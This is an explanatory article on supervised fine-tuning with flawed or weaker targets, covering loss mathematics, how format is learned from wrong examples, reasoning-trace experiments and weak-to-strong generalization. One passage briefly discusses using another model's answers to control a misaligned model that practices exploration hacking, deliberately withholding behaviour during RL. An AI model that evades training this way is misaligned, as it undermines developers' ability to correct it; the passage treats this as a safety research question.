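# Supervised fine-tuning on low-quality examples before preference training

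## Post-training in stages, and what a low-quality target is

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training an AI assistant in which a language model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. SFT comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and usually before further training on preferences or rewards. The answers that the model learns to reproduce in SFT are called targets.

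Descriptions of the procedure tend to assume good targets. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the first step of the usual pipeline as SFT on high-quality data for the task. In practice the data often falls short. Contractors make mistakes, and a developer may have nothing better than a smaller model's answers. SFT on such targets can give a model a usable answer layout while making its answers worse, so later training starts from a damaged model. Experimental results partly conflict on how severe the damage is and how much of it later training repairs.

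### One prompt through the stages

A base model has been pretrained to continue text but not yet trained to answer anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then runs on into the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a deadline in a gambling law and a remark about the calendar of 2009. It has learned the fact but not the habit of answering and stopping. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch, because pretraining fits the statistics of text while the user wants a particular thing done. The mismatch also affects the content of answers, since people of every level of skill wrote the pretraining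 text. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it in half of its replies.

For SFT, a person writes a target for the prompt, such as "George W. Bush was president in 2006." Training then raises the probability of each token in the target, including the marker that ends the text, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) warn in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that if the training code masks out this marker, the model does not learn to end a summary and often keeps generating text. Stopping, length, tags, answer markers and conversation turns are part of an answer's format, while whether Bush is the right name is a matter of task quality.

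Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with comparisons. The SFT model produces two answers to the prompt, perhaps one with the name and dates of office and one with the name and three paragraphs on foreign policy, and a person marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), often with an algorithm called PPO, to train the language model to get high predicted scores, with a penalty for drifting far from a fixed reference policy, normally the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model, and it also measures change from a reference policy. The SFT model is therefore usually both the starting point for preference training and the reference against which change is measured.

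Developers don't need a human judge when a program can check the answer. For this prompt, the program might search the reply for the string "George W. Bush"; for code, it would run tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method RL with verifiable rewards and applied it after both SFT and preference training. The method keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. The order varies. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two SFT models that each go into RL with verifiable rewards rather than RLHF. The report's reason is that every prompt had an unambiguous check, so a reward model would only have added noise. It uses a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each sampled answer against the others sampled for the same prompt.

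Lambert gives the same prompt about 2006 to Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training. It answers in two sentences, giving the name and the dates of both terms, and then stops.

### How SFT became the starting point

The early evidence for an SFT stage before RLHF was mixed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 60,000 human labels to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. They started RL from the pretrained model in one version and from a model first trained with SFT on human-written summaries in the other. Labelers preferred the version without SFT on 80% of the Reddit posts and 74% of the news articles, but the version with SFT scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with the human summary.

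Copying accounts for most of this. Without SFT, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news, compared with 6% and 30% with SFT first. Copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked thirty summaries of each sort and found 26 (Reddit) and 29 (news) accurate without SFT, compared with 11 and 20 with it. The labels are weak evidence that SFT did harm, because the same labelers preferred the first three sentences of a post to a human-written summary 97% of the time, and the researchers suspected them of treating copying as a quick test of accuracy.

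Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, supervised their labelers much more closely and used SFT from the start. They fine-tuned a model on a filtered set of about 123,000 Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries, holding out a small share. They used the resulting model to initialize both the reward model and the RL policy, and as the reference model for the KL penalty. Labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT-only model ten times as large.

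Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave full marks to 23% of the human summaries, 20% of those from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, and 45% of those from the RLHF model of the same size. SFT had brought the model roughly level with the human summaries it was trained to imitate, and RL then took it well past them. Some of the RLHF models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, but a clear preference remained after the researchers controlled for length. They also identified a weakness of SFT, which gives the model an incentive to put probability on every demonstration, including low-quality ones.

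Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to general requests and produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. SFT used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the RL stage 31,000. These three stages became the standard sequence. Labelers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, the SFT model, and the SFT model further trained with RL. This ranking is evidence that each stage helped, but it doesn't show that RL needed the SFT stage, because all of these RL models started from an SFT model.

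### Ways for a target to be poor

A low-quality target is one that is wrong, or worse than what the model being trained could produce. Quality therefore depends partly on the model, and the same sentence can be a good target for a small model but a poor one for a large model. Four cases recur in the experiments, and they need to be treated separately because any damage they cause happens in different ways.

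The simplest kind of low-quality target has the right form but the wrong content. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) built targets that answer 655 + 115 with 26, inside correct tags. They also added six types of error to worked solutions to school maths problems, based on mistakes a model had made: bad arithmetic, an invented number, the wrong operator, a valid number in the wrong place, a superfluous step, and a missing step. In some targets they corrupted only the reasoning or only the final answer.

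That last refinement matters because natural wrong answers are seldom wrong throughout. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) used two Qwen models to grade the intermediate steps of 10,000 wrong answers from each dataset, and both rated most of the reasoning correct. The exact share may be off because the graders are language models, but a filter that discards every answer with a wrong result will clearly remove a good deal of sound reasoning.

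A target can also be correct but weaker than the model's own answer. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue and the contractor writes "Because air scatters sunlight." A strong model would have added that air scatters short wavelengths more, which is why the sky looks blue. Training on the contractor's answer makes the model less likely to give the better explanation.

Some targets are correct but written in another model's style. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* reports that Qwen models trained on a small Llama model's replies to everyday chat prompts stopped laying out their reasoning in mathematical notation and headings, and some of them became much worse at competition maths. Replies from stronger models (Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5) also lowered the Qwen models' scores, so a weak teacher is not the whole explanation. Such targets fit the definition of low quality awkwardly,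 because a reader might rate every one of them above the student's own reply, but they are included here because training on them can make the student worse. They are also common. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, leading models now need synthetic data, which is data that another AI model has at least partly generated, to reach the frontier.

Finally, a target may go beyond the model's knowledge. For example, it may correctly give the birthplace of a minor poet who hardly appears in the pretraining text, leaving the model with nothing to connect the fact to. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) attributed 18.7% of the cases that SFT left unlearned to gaps in the base model's knowledge. The examples that the model does learn may be more troublesome, because they teach it to answer questions about other minor poets just as confidently without giving it the facts to do so.

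### Hurt or helped, compared with what

Experiments on low-quality targets often seem to contradict each other only because they use different baselines. The three natural baselines are the source of the targets, the same model before SFT, and the same model trained on good targets. In an invented example, a tuned model scores 50 out of 100 on a set of maths problems. Its developers then train it on answers from a weaker source that scores 30, and its score falls to 35. With good targets it would have scored 58.

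| Baseline | Its score | The result of 35 against it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the targets | 30 | gain of 5 |
| Same model before SFT | 50 | loss of 15 |
| Same model trained on good targets | 58 | loss of 23 |

Both "the student surpassed its teacher" and "fine-tuning lowered the model's score by nearly a third" accurately describe this result. Which one matters depends on the decision at hand. Someone asking whether a model can outgrow weak supervision will compare its score with the source's, though this can be a very low bar, because a source whose answers are all wrong scores zero. Someone deciding whether to run SFT at all needs the model's score from before SFT. Comparing the fine-tuned model with one trained on good targets shows how much a developer could gain from better data.

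Published numbers do not always allow all three comparisons. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B, a small open base model, on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The model scored 43.61% after training on correct solutions and 13.80% after training on fully corrupted ones, averaged over the kinds of corruption, a difference of about 30 points. Both figures are pass@2, the share of problems for which at least one of two sampled answers is correct. They report 21.99% for the untuned model, but that is pass@1, which allows only one try. A second try cannot lower the share of problems solved and can at most double it, so the untuned model's pass@2 must lie between 21.99% and 43.98%, assuming the same prompts and scoring. Training on corrupted solutions therefore lowered the model's pass@2 by at least eight points. Training on correct solutions probably raised it, but these figures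 do not prove that.

Comparing scores with the model before SFT can also mislead because of format. Suppose the invented case starts from a base model instead. It also gets half of the problems right, but the grading program can parse only 40% of its answers, so it scores about 20. SFT on the same poor targets teaches it the format but lowers its accuracy to 35%, so its score rises from 20 to 35 even though its mathematics gets worse. A tuned model already knows the format, so it has no formatting gain to offset the loss in accuracy. For this reason, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, treats task-specific SFT as optional for a strong instruction-tuned model on GSM8K, and recommends a short warm-up on a few hundred worked solutions only if the outputs are malformed.

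It is also unsafe to assume that a base model lacks the format. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which also used OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K, found that before any fine-tuning the model could often produce coherent answers in the correct format but with the wrong result. Misra and colleagues ran RL on the same model with no SFT and got badly formatted reasoning. The most likely explanation is that the two teams asked for different formats, a plain-text layout in one case and tagged reasoning in the other. A claim that a model "has the format" is meaningful only if it specifies which format.

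### Demonstrations of harder tasks

SFT on human demonstrations needs people who can do the task. Almost anyone can summarize a Reddit post, but few can write a long proof or a sound change to a large codebase. Once a model does such work better than the people writing its demonstrations, those demonstrations are low-quality targets, however carefully they are written. People may still be able to judge the work after they can no longer demonstrate it well, since, as Rafailov and colleagues note, comparisons of answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Developers would then follow poor SFT with better preference training, and safety would depend on how much of the SFT's effect the preference training can undo. Ziegler and colleagues' experiment is a reason not to rely on this too heavily, because the labelers rewarded copying even in a task as easy as summarizing the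 news.

Developers may also choose an unsuitable source on purpose. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* considers SFT on another model's answers as a way to control a misaligned model, in particular one that engages in exploration hacking, which means avoiding the behaviour during RL that the training is meant to reinforce. In this case, developers accept some loss of ability in exchange for control, and they need to know how much of the lost ability they can recover.

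## How output format is learned from flawed examples

### The loss and its minimum

SFT changes a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For a prompt x and a target made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, *PriFT* (2026), a paper on weighting tokens in SFT, gives the loss as a sum over the target's tokens:

loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the target's next token, given the prompt and the preceding part of the target. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a very unlikely token adds a lot. Training averages the loss over all examples. Standard SFT gives every token a weight of 1, so a full stop counts as much as the answer to the problem, and no term in the formula depends on whether that answer is right.

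To see where this leads, take a single prompt and let q be the distribution of the targets that people wrote for it. As *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, maximising the likelihood of data amounts to minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the data and the model. The average loss splits into two parts:

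average loss = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

H(q), the entropy of the targets, depends only on how much the targets vary, so training can't change it. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the targets, including their errors.

Suppose ten contractors answer the same sum, and seven write 72, the right answer, while three write 62. The loss is lowest when the model answers 72 with probability 0.7 and 62 with probability 0.3. A model that always answered 72 would have an infinite loss, because it would assign a probability of zero to three of the targets. If all ten write 62, the loss is lowest when the model always answers 62.

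Real training usually stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. Most prompts have one target, which the model trains on only a few times. What it learns therefore depends heavily on which parts of the targets are quickest to learn.

### One flawed solution, token by token

GSM8K solutions end with four hash marks followed by the final number, so that a program can find the answer. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total, which is 72. Suppose a contractor forgets to carry and writes: "In May she sold 48/2 = 24 clips. In total she sold 48+24 = 62 clips. #### 62".

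The table shows one training step for five tokens of this target. The probabilities are invented, for a base model that can add but has not been trained on this layout. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss raises the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, shown in the last column, where p is the target token's probability.

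| Target token | What comes before it | p before training | Loss | Push (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | "48/2 =" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 62 | "48+24 =" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| #### | the last sentence | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 62 | "####" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| end of text | the final number | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

Within this one example, training treats the wrong sum and the correct answer marker almost identically. The model gives both a low probability, so both cause large updates. The second 62 causes a small update because the model's input includes the contractor's text up to that point, and the model can copy the number from there. Copying is the right behavior, since the number after the marker should match the result of the working.

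The difference comes from the other examples. All 7,473 training solutions in GSM8K have the marker in the same position, followed by a number, so their training updates add up. Few, if any, of the other solutions contain 48+24. The next flawed target may claim that 31 − 6 = 28, which raises the probability of a different token in a different context and does little to make 62 more likely after 48+24. Content tokens vary with the problem, so a model needs many more examples to learn anything general from them, good or bad. Errors that follow a pattern are an exception. If the contractors always forget to carry, the updates reinforce each other as they do for the format tokens, and the model can learn the mistake as a rule.

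*Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing this directly. The researchers used data that teaches models to call software tools, in which an answer typically contains the fields "Thought", "Action" and "Action Input", in order. They took 1% of the data, shuffled the answers among the prompts, and fine-tuned a model on this sample. The shuffled answers had the right layout but generally responded to the wrong question. The researchers then took correctly matched answers and compared each token's loss under the tuned model with its loss under the original. They labelled a token "reasoning" if its loss had risen and "boilerplate" if it had not.

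For tokens that are clearly formatting, such as brackets and field names, the loss rose in only 0.82% of cases in one dataset and 2.62% in the other. The model had learned the layout from answers to other questions. The labels for the remaining tokens also make sense. In an answer about phones on Amazon, the method labelled the "smart_phones" part of a function name as reasoning, but not the "amazon_api_v2" part, which Ye and colleagues think is common to many function names. When the whole name appeared again in the "Action" field, the method labelled it boilerplate because the model could copy it from the line above, like the second 62 in the table.

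Learning format from flawed examples depends on the examples sharing a layout. Ye and colleagues warn that their method may fail when the boilerplate varies a lot. By the same reasoning, examples from ten contractors who each use a different layout would probably teach format much more slowly than examples from ten who use the same layout but make different mistakes.

Ordinary SFT may overfit the boilerplate. Ye and colleagues gave more weight in training to whichever group of tokens had the higher loss, usually the reasoning tokens. This raised the average score on four tool-use benchmarks from 52.5 to 59.3 for Llama 3 8B, and from 55.4 to 60.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. Their targets were mostly sound, but with flawed targets the same weighting would train the model more strongly on incorrect reasoning.

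Other weighting schemes might work better with flawed data. *PriFT* describes a family of schemes that give more weight to tokens the model already assigns a high probability. In the Natalia example, such a scheme would make the model learn less from the wrong sum, but also less from the answer marker, since both start out improbable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists a method that scales each token's update by how consistent its gradient is with that of the whole batch. This method should preserve learning of the marker, since every example trains it in the same direction, and reduce learning from the wrong sum.

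### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If a model learns format so easily, SFT may teach it little else. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a model gains its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment (here, all the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

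"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no RL. People judged its answers as good as or better than those of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in 43% of comparisons. In a manual check of 50 answers, the researchers found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. Adding 30 example conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. Adding six examples with prescribed structures, such as a product page with named sections, enabled the model to write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, although it had never trained on a marketing plan.

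These experiments suggest that models can learn format with little training, but the examples were good. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 unfiltered answers from the question site Stack Exchange, it scored half a point lower on a six-point scale than after training on filtered answers. It's hard to tell how much of the difference reflects content, because the filter removed answers for style as well as for low votes. ChatGPT also graded the answers under instructions that reserved the top mark for those with headings, bullet points or numbered lists.

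Their training runs also showed that loss tracks quality only loosely. As training continued, the model's perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers (which rises with the average loss per token) rose, but the answers it generated improved. They chose the final version of the model by hand.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 100 to as many as 10,000 examples of maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores followed a power law, proportional to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task, so each tenfold increase in data multiplied the score by the same factor. Scores showed no sign of levelling off at 1,000 examples.

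To find out what models learn from additional fine-tuning examples, researchers collected the wrong answers that Llama 3 models gave after training on 0, 100, 1,000 and all of the available examples, and had GPT-4o classify the mistakes. Format errors fell sharply by 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. Misra and colleagues used a similarly small set, 50 form-only samples, to teach only the layout of a reasoning trace.

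Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the total number of mistakes correlates more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 in maths). The error counts themselves are better evidence than these correlations, which are weak support because they appear to be calculated from only four levels of training and because almost any wrong answer to a maths problem contains a reasoning error.

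Another of their experiments shows how easily a judge can mistake format for ability. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K solutions. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. When asked which of the two replies was better, GPT-4o chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time, evidently because of the LIMA copy's conversational style and despite its wrong answers. On multi-step questions, however, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

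Raghavendra and colleagues also dispute that knowledge comes only from pretraining. They fine-tuned models on 100 news events that happened after the pretraining data ended, then asked questions that required combining an event with another fact. Fine-tuning raised a base model's score from 12 to 37 out of 100, and raised the score of a model already trained on multi-step reasoning from 27 to 55. SFT can therefore add some usable facts, though even the better model still missed nearly half of the questions.

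### A definition by program length

Part of this dispute is about definitions, because nobody had said how few examples count as "small" or what score counts as having a capability. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace these terms with a measurement in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*.

In their definition, a task consists of a set of possible inputs with their probabilities, a set of possible outputs, and a rule for scoring an output. For school maths, the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The complexity of a task T at a score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least δ on average. A program that solves school maths from nothing would have to be very long. The program may be much shorter if it can use a pretrained model's weights θ, whose length doesn't count:

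C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is that many useful tasks are complex on their own but have short programs once a pretrained model is available. The definition sets no threshold for "short" or "high". Instead, the researchers plot the best score they can reach at each program length. A program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples and the code to train on them, or a small set of extra weights.

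The pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K unaided. OLMo3 32B reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes. With 151 kilobytes it reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. These results are compatible with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding. A short program can be enough for a high score, but the last few points require a far longer one, so whether adaptation looks superficial depends on the target score. For a smaller model, SmolLM3 3B, the GSM8K score stopped rising only at programs of around 6 gigabytes.

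Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only give upper bounds on complexity, since no procedure can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. Their measure also leaves out the effort of finding the program, which limits what it implies for flawed SFT data. A short program that makes a good model score well may exist, but ordinary training on a given dataset may not find it. A small change can also be harmful, since a one-line instruction to answer 62 to everything is an even shorter program.

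Some evidence from model internals suggests that SFT changes much of the network very little. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their SFT versions layer by layer. In OLMo2 32B, a similarity score with a maximum of 1 stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The layers that SFT usually changes most are apparently not the best ones to train for maths. When the researchers trained only the middle layers of a model on maths, it scored 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% when training was spread over all the layers. These results do not establish that the last layers hold the format and the middle ones the ability.

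### Reasoning structure, between format and content

Long reasoning traces don't fit well into either of the two groups of tokens described so far. In such a trace, a model tries an approach, checks it, abandons it and tries another. The order of these steps is neither a layout convention nor a fact about the problem.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, measured how much the content of reasoning steps and their structure each matter. They took 4,618 correct maths reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and altered them in different ways. Some versions changed the content by replacing digits with random ones or removing sentences with words such as "wait". Another version had the same number of traces, all of which had reached wrong answers. Other versions disrupted the structure by shuffling steps, deleting them, or replacing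 them with correct steps from other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and averaged its scores on four maths benchmarks.

| Training traces | What changed | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before SFT) | – | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | – | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers | content | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits random | content | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits random | content | 62.0 |
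| 100% of digits random | content | 2.7 |
| All sentences with reasoning keywords removed | content | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | structure | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | structure | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced from other problems | structure | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues' table lists an average of 56.7 for the model before SFT, but the model's four scores average 54.2, the figure used elsewhere in the paper. Measured against 54.2, training on shuffled steps slightly improves the model, while deleting or replacing steps still makes it worse.

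Small differences in this table mean little. AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so the drop from 40% with correct traces to 30% with wrong ones is a difference of three problems. Removing half of the keyword sentences gave a higher average (65.9) than removing a fifth of them (62.3), which is probably noise. The losses of 10 to 22 points from structural changes are too large to dismiss as noise.

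The loss is lowest when the model's predictions match how often each digit appears in the training targets, which helps explain the sudden collapse when every digit is random. If 70% of the digits are replaced with random digits from 0 to 9, a place that should hold a 4 still holds a 4 about 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the other 70%), while each other digit appears 7% of the time. A model that matched this distribution would still give 4 the highest probability. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time and the targets contain no information about arithmetic. With 70% replaced, the correct digit remains the most likely because the errors are spread evenly across the digits. If every replacement had been the same wrong digit, that digit would have been the most likely.

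The traces with wrong answers were probably less flawed than the name suggests. Many may have had errors at only a few points, like the wrong answers in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*.

Models trained on reasoning traces with shuffled or deleted steps looked as though they were reasoning. After training on fully shuffled traces, more than 92% of replies opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Compared with before SFT, the model trained with two thirds of the steps deleted gave answers nine times as long and used 45 times as many reasoning keywords, but its average score of 53.5 was no better. The models picked up these words easily, as they would a format, but learning when to use them was harder.

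*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found a similar split in the loss after SFT on long traces from two reasoning models. Among the 10% of tokens with the highest loss, the most common words marked logical transitions rather than carrying out the details of a step. A tag becomes predictable after a few examples because it always appears in the same place. Words that signal a change of approach stay hard to predict because they depend on how the current approach is going.

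Li and colleagues also trained the model on the short worked solutions that come with their maths dataset. Its average score fell to about 44, ten points lower than before SFT, whereas long traces with wrong answers had raised it by nine. For this model, the form of the reasoning mattered more than whether the final answer was right. This result can support the superficial alignment hypothesis if reasoning structure counts as format, but it would also mean that format alone can move maths scores by about ten points in either direction. If reasoning structure counts as content instead, the result implies that SFT can teach content with a few thousand examples.

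Another of their results supports the first reading. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, models trained on long traces scored about as well as the original models when a perfect checker picked the best of 2 to 16 attempts. The original models could already reach many of those solutions, but not reliably on the first try. Llama 3.1 8B, which solved under 10% of the problems even with eight attempts, gained very little from the same training.

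### Counting unreadable answers as wrong

Most of the scores above come from programs that count an unreadable answer as wrong, so they mix format with ability, as in the invented case of the base model whose score rose while its mathematics got worse. Such a score is a product of two rates:

score = (share of answers the grader can read) × (share of readable answers that are right)

A published score usually doesn't separate a model's ability to work out an answer from its ability to present it in the expected format. Some of the gain from the 545-byte program that took OLMo3 32B to 72.2% may therefore come from showing the model how to present answers it could already work out.

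Format errors can account for a large share of a model's failures after SFT. *FormaFin* (2026) trains models to turn questions about financial reports into logical formulas, which a separate program then solves. After SFT, Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.9%, and 82 of its 143 formulas were unusable. The researchers checked these 82 by hand and found that 56 had malformed parameter lists, usually because of missing parentheses, 21 ran past the length limit, and 5 had other syntax errors. After RL, only one formula was unusable, and the score rose by 62 points.

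If those 143 formulas are representative of the whole test, the solver could read 43% of the SFT model's formulas, and roughly 82% of the readable ones were right. Fixing the syntax while keeping that 82% unchanged would have raised the score to about 81%, which accounts for about three quarters of the gain. This estimate could be off, because questions with simpler formulas are probably easier both to answer and to write out. It is still enough to show that the 34.9% score badly understates the model's financial reasoning.

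A loss of format can also look like a loss of ability. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) tried RL on GSM8K with a very small model, and the number of correct answers fell from 24 to 16 out of 1,319. After RL, the grader could extract an answer from only 75.6% of the outputs. If every answer had been readable before, losing a quarter of them at random would have left about 18 of the 24 correct answers, so most of the apparent loss of ability could be a loss of format. The counts are too small to be sure. The model got 21 correct after a warm-up with SFT on worked solutions, which suggests that a readable layout doesn't help a model that can solve hardly any of the problems.

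Sometimes the fault is in the grader. According to *What Broke & Why*, the most common reason that a GSM8K training run looks broken is a broken answer parser. A looser parser introduces other errors. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that simple string matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently and accepts replies that mention the right answer without giving it as their answer. For their multi-step questions, they used GPT-4o to grade the answers against a key. This avoids both problems but relies on the same model that had preferred wrong maths in a friendly style. The key made grading much easier, but readers can check the results better when a study reports the share of readable answers alongside the score.

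## How training on weaker answers copies their errors

### A hundred targets, forty of them right

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) gives a real example of a weak model's mistake. Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many, so John has 25. The weak model adds five without doubling first and answers 15.

Suppose a developer collects 100 targets for this problem and only 40 of them give the correct answer, 25. A model that imitated the targets perfectly would give each answer a probability equal to its share of the targets. If it sampled its answers, it would be right 40% of the time. If it always gave its most likely answer, it would always be right if fewer than 40 targets shared any one wrong answer, and always wrong if more than 40 did.

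| The 60 wrong targets | Sampled answers that are right | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty different numbers, three targets each | 40% | 25 (right) |
| 30 give 15, and 30 give 20 | 40% | 25 (right) |
| All 60 give 15 | 40% | 15 (wrong) |

The right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong answer, even if most of the targets are wrong. Random errors partly cancel because they are spread across different wrong answers, while a shared mistake can become the most common answer. Over many such problems, a model trained on random errors would nearly always be right, though a wrong number will occasionally be the most common by chance. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so random errors cancel only if more than half of the targets are right.

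This case is idealised, but it gives the lowest SFT loss. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) call the resulting tendency to spread probability over all the targets "mass-covering".

Unlike the perfect imitator, real models start with probabilities from pretraining, which may already favour 25. They are also more likely to learn errors that follow a pattern across problems, such as forgetting to carry. Overlooking "twice" also follows a pattern, because the word's presence in the prompt predicts the mistake.

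### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how far a strong model can surpass a weaker one that supplies its training labels. The weak model stood in for humans who supervise a system more capable than themselves. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger base model on those labels. They also fine-tuned the same larger model on correct labels to set a ceiling for comparison. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

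Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. In a side experiment on classifying images, the supervisor scored 56.6% and the student scored 64.2%, with a ceiling of 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%. A less capable student scored 60.7%, but its ceiling was only 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 57.8%.

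| Task | What the model predicts | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | one of two labels | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | the best move | near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the gap is small |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | which of two replies people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

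Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but PGR leaves out the student's score before fine-tuning. The invented model that fell from 50 to 35 still has a PGR of 5/28, or about 18%, because its source scored 30 and its ceiling was 58. In chess, students with much weaker supervisors also sometimes did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning.

The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor was consistently high on all three tasks, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of test questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the two must give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions, even if the student matches every correct answer.

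The student copied its supervisor more as training went on. When the gap between the two was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. The researchers expect that plain fine-tuning on unlimited data would lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

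Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. The researchers suggest that a pretrained model can't easily fit another model's errors from limited data. They reduced the copying further with a "confidence loss", which replaces part of the weak label with the student's own prediction, rounded to a definite yes or no. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

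### Equal accuracy, different errors

The worked example implies that two sets of targets with the same accuracy can have very different effects. Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a set of science questions. They used a mid-sized model to turn each question into a list of numerical features, then trained simple classifiers on these. The weak supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. In this case, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

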